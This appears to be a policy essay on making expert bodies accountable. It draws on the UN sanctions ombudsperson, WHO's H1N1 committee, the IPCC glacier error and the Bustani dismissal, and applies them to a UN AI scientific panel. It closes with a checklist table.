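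The body's honest mistakes, careless procedure and misconduct need different consequences. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for falsely reassuring the people of L'Aquila before an earthquake killed more than 300 of them. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. Experts who could go to prison for a wrong reassurance would have good reason never to reassure anyone. It makes more sense to require a correction for an honest mistake, have careless work redone, and dismiss anyone who hid a payment.

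### Why a fast expert body is hard to check

Few outsiders can judge whether a technical reason is good, and most of them come from the same small field as the experts, so they may share the experts' blind spots. The people affected did not elect the experts and can't vote them out. In an emergency, the body acts first and explains later, by which time a company may have lost several days of business.

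Secret evidence makes an international body harder to hold to account, as happened with the UN Security Council's sanctions on suspected terrorists. In October 2001 the Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. Kadi could neither see the evidence nor challenge it. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measure against him, largely because nobody had told him the case against him.

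The Council then created an independent ombudsperson, who hears from the person listed, asks governments for information and recommends whether to remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012, after 11 years.

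An AI body could copy this arrangement when it halts a company's model because of secret evidence. A reviewer with security clearance would examine the evidence, and the halt would end unless governments chose to continue it. The reviewer should be in place before the first halt, because few companies could wait 11 years for one.

### A flu committee with secret members

On 11 June 2009 WHO declared swine flu a pandemic, after consulting an emergency committee of outside experts. It named only the committee's chair, and said secrecy would protect the other members from outside pressure. The declaration was worth a lot of money to vaccine makers because some governments had signed contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. The disease turned out milder than many had feared, and several governments were left with far more vaccine than they could use.

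WHO published the members' names in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. Several had declared research funding or consulting work from companies that made flu drugs or vaccines. WHO had known about these ties, but nobody outside the organization could judge whether it had handled them properly.

By then a review was under way. According to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, the Director-General had proposed it and the Executive Board agreed in January 2010. Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired it. This time the members' names were public, and WHO's *IHR Review Committee Members* (2011) lists them with their posts. Several were serving health officials, who understood the work but belonged to the same profession as the people under review.

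The reviewers published preliminary findings for comment before their last meeting in March 2011. *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2011) reported that the draft cleared WHO of malfeasance. The final report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), reached the same verdict but criticised WHO for keeping the flu committee's membership secret. WHO usually named an expert committee's members once its meeting ended, often the same day, but the flu committee served for more than a year. The reviewers thought that withholding the names for so long had fed suspicion that WHO had something to hide. They recommended better rules for appointing emergency committees and managing conflicts of interest. WHO now publishes the members' names and a summary of their declared interests while a committee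 is still at work.

Other reforms came slowly. WHO's governing assembly urged governments to support the review's 15 recommendations, but it could not make them do so. One recommendation was a $100 million emergency fund. WHO set up such a fund only in 2015, after Ebola had killed more than 10,000 people in West Africa.

### The glacier that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC published a report stating that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The authors had relied on a report by WWF, an environmental campaign group, whose claim went back to a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors did not follow up properly. Governments did not catch the error because they check only the summary line by line, and the claim was in the full report. The IPCC admitted the error in January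 2010, almost three years after publication.

In March the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee of 12 led by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton, finished in August. It did not re-examine the climate science. It judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that:

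- editors did not always make sure that authors dealt with reviewers' comments
- authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them
- the IPCC had no small group to make decisions between the yearly meetings of governments
- it had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors

In 2011 governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for handling suspected errors, and set up an executive committee. The IPCC also rewrote its guidance on how authors should express uncertainty. The academies had wanted the executive committee to include people from outside the IPCC, but governments filled it with the IPCC's own leaders. The academies also recommended a new chair for each assessment, but Rajendra Pachauri, already in his second term, stayed until 2015.

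The IPCC's leaders and WHO's Director-General had themselves asked for the reviews of their organizations, and both bodies avoided or delayed some of the recommendations that would have hurt them most. A charter could deal with this by setting the date of the first outside review in advance and requiring a public answer to each recommendation within, say, six months.

### What each tool can catch

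| Tool | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons and dissents | Weak arguments and overconfident findings | Stronger findings that members dropped to reach agreement |
| Fixed terms and recall | Members who neglect the work or break the rules | Mistakes by people who follow the rules |
| Budget control | Waste, and work outside the mandate | The difference between a bad report and an unwelcome one |
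| Outside inspection | Broken procedures and hidden interests | Errors that the inspectors' own profession shares |
| Appeal to a court or tribunal | Unlawful or unfair decisions against a particular person or company | Bad advice, and failure to act |
| Renewal votes | A body that is no longer useful | Individual errors |
| Scored forecasts | Overconfidence and steady bias | Misjudged risks of events too rare to count |
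| Later review by a citizens' assembly | Priorities and risk limits that the public rejects | Technical errors |

Published reasons are the easiest of these tools to provide, but they are less useful when a panel's members must all agree on them. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa, the UN panel's co-chair, told governments in June that the first report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree "build toward the center". Readers can't see what the members left out, so they can test only what the members agreed to write. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to help by publishing summaries of its meetings, the evidence it received and its replies to outside experts' comments.

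Governments can misuse recall and budget control. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, of mismanagement and pressed for his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have let his inspectors in and weakened the case for war. The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and other governments feared that the organisation would collapse without the money. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. A year later the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff complaints against many international bodies, ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

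Governments still need some way to remove an expert who takes bribes or never turns up. The EU planned for this on its AI panel. A draft rule quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would have the Commission replace an expert dismissed during their term. To prevent another Bustani case, a charter should list the grounds for dismissal, give the expert a hearing and let a tribunal suspend the dismissal until it rules.

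Scored forecasts are the only tool here that tests directly whether the experts were right. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a panel gave to event *i*, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *n* is the number of events, then

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

The panel's forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose a panel gives each of 20 possible incidents a 10% chance of happening within a year, and six of them happen. Its score is (6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01)/20, which is also 0.25, so it did no better than answering 50% every time. If the incidents were independent and each really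 had a 10% chance, the probability of six or more happening would be only about 1%, so governments would have good reason to think that the panel underestimates risk.

The UN panel does not yet write forecasts that anyone could score. In its July report, it wrote that AI agents "will soon complete tasks" that take programmers days or weeks, if progress continues at the same rate. The prediction gives no date or required success rate, so nobody can later judge whether it was right. Forecasts would not conflict with the panel's duty to avoid recommending policy, because the panel can estimate how likely something is without advising governments what to do.

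### What the UN panel answers for

The UN panel answers mainly to the General Assembly, which can question its co-chairs up to twice a year. The first session took place on 19 June 2026, 12 days before the panel published its report. Governments could ask how the members worked but could not challenge findings they had not read. The EU had to ask what the main conclusions were. Holding one of the two sessions a month or so after each annual report would make the questions much more useful.

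Governments also want different things from the panel. According to the UN Transcripts record, India asked it to keep strictly to its mandate, avoid prescribing policy and give opportunities as much attention as risks. The Philippines wanted specific recommendations for developing countries. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because making them would quickly politicise it. His answer was right under the mandate, but the panel answers to 193 governments and can nearly always find some that approve of what it has done.

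Individual members have stricter duties, because the UN has general rules for its "experts on mission". Under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), they are "accountable to the United Nations for the proper discharge of their functions". A member who helps manage a business, or has a financial interest in one, must sell the interest or step aside if their UN position could benefit them or the business. So even without a policy of its own, the panel has a basic recusal rule. The rule does not clearly cover an ordinary employee who owns no shares. Outsiders also can't tell whether anyone has followed it, because members file financial statements only if the Secretary-General asks, and the statements stay confidential. The Secretary-General decides whether there is a conflict, after consulting the General Assembly.

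The same regulations bar members from revealing non-public information outside the normal course of their duties unless the body that appointed them, in this case the General Assembly, agrees. Read literally, this rule might require a member to get permission from the world's governments before telling the public how colleagues had weakened a finding.

The panel has given members a partial way round this. Bengio said in June that before publication each member reads the whole report and decides whether to sign off on it. Anyone who disagrees can have their disagreement noted at the end, and no single member can block publication. Nobody did so for the first report. A member who objects to one paragraph may be reluctant to reject a whole report, so dissents would probably be more common if members could attach them to particular findings.

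The panel faces no formal penalty if its findings are wrong. The UN General Assembly resolution has no procedure for correcting a finding or removing a member. The members are unpaid, so they cannot be penalized through their salaries. A company that lost customers because of a mistaken finding could not sue the members, because UN experts are immune from legal action over what they say and write in their work. Only the Secretary-General can lift that immunity. The International Court of Justice upheld this protection in 1999, after companies in Malaysia sued a UN expert, Param Cumaraswamy, for defamation over a magazine interview about the country's courts.

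Governments can still ignore a panel that makes mistakes, stop donating to it or choose other members in 2029. These consequences are enough for honest mistakes, and harsher ones would make the panel more timid in its reports. The lack of a correction procedure is harder to defend. The panel has promised "a commitment to revision", but anyone who finds an error needs to know where to send it and when to expect a reply. The panel could adopt a version of the IPCC's error procedure without asking governments for permission.

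The most serious consequence the panel could face is losing its mandate. During a review of the Global Digital Compact, which will take place in September 2027 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. This is weaker than a sunset clause because the resolution does not require a vote or specify what happens if none is held.

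The timing is also awkward, because the panel will present its first full annual report at the Global Dialogue on 3–4 May 2027, leaving governments about four months to judge it. Members who want the panel to survive will have a motive to avoid offending governments in that report. Because the review also covers the rest of the Compact, a government could offer to support the panel in exchange for something unrelated. An independent evaluation would give governments a better basis for their judgment. The science academies took less than six months to review the IPCC, so a similar team that started by March 2027 could finish in time.

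### Does tight control make the body too slow?

Every check takes time, and governments and companies can lobby anyone who can delay a decision. Council on Foreign Relations fellow Tony Oweke notes that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, while the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Bustani's dismissal supports the worry about political pressure.

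The usual reply is that the body can act first and face review soon afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly suggested that the UN panel publish preliminary drafts of its reports once a working group had approved them, and final versions later. In an emergency, an inspector could stop a model at once, and a reviewer would examine the decision while the halt was still in force.

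This reply is mostly convincing, but it depends on the review taking place. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and the suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker and colleagues point out that officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion, with no process set out in law. The government acted quickly, but no independent reviewer had to judge whether it was right. The flu review did take place, but it reached WHO's governing assembly 23 months after the pandemic declaration, far too late to change what governments spent.

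Reviewers who know how events turned out may also judge unfairly. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to students, who rated the same decision as worse when the patient did badly. Critics attacked WHO for overreacting to a flu that proved mild. Five years later it waited months to declare an emergency over Ebola, and some observers think the earlier criticism had made it cautious. WHO also worried about how the affected countries would react, so nobody can say how much the criticism mattered. An AI body can protect itself by recording, on the day of each decision, what it knew and how likely it thought the danger was, so that reviewers can judge the decision on that record.

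Acting before review also works only when someone can undo the action. If the body publishes a security flaw or approves the release of a model's weights, reviewers can only assign blame afterward. Those decisions need a second independent opinion beforehand, even if getting one takes a few days.

### A checklist for a charter

Some bodies need fewer safeguards than others. A panel that only gives advice can do without an appeals tribunal, but governments should reject a charter that gives inspectors or officials emergency powers without creating such a tribunal. The table applies the questions to the UN panel as it stood in early December 2026.

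| Question to ask of the charter | UN panel |
|---|---|
| Who can demand an explanation, and must the body reply in writing? | The General Assembly, up to twice a year, with no duty to reply in writing |
| Can people affected by the body's work complain directly? | The resolution provides no way to do so |
| Must the body publish its reasons, how sure it is and who disagreed? | Partly: a member's disagreement can go at the end of a report |
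| Is there a deadline for correcting errors? | No |
| Can governments remove a member only on listed grounds, after a hearing? | The resolution has no removal procedure |
| Could the body survive if its largest funder left? | Uncertain: it relies on voluntary contributions |
| Can a cleared outsider examine any secret evidence? | No provision, though the panel mostly uses published research |
| Can someone harmed by a decision get it reversed quickly? | Not needed: the panel makes no binding decisions |
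| Does an outside review start on a date fixed in advance? | No, although governments may reconsider the mandate in 2027 |
| Does the mandate end unless governments renew it? | Unclear |
| Does the body make forecasts that somebody else scores? | No |
| Who checks whether the body carried out a review's recommendations? | Nobody |
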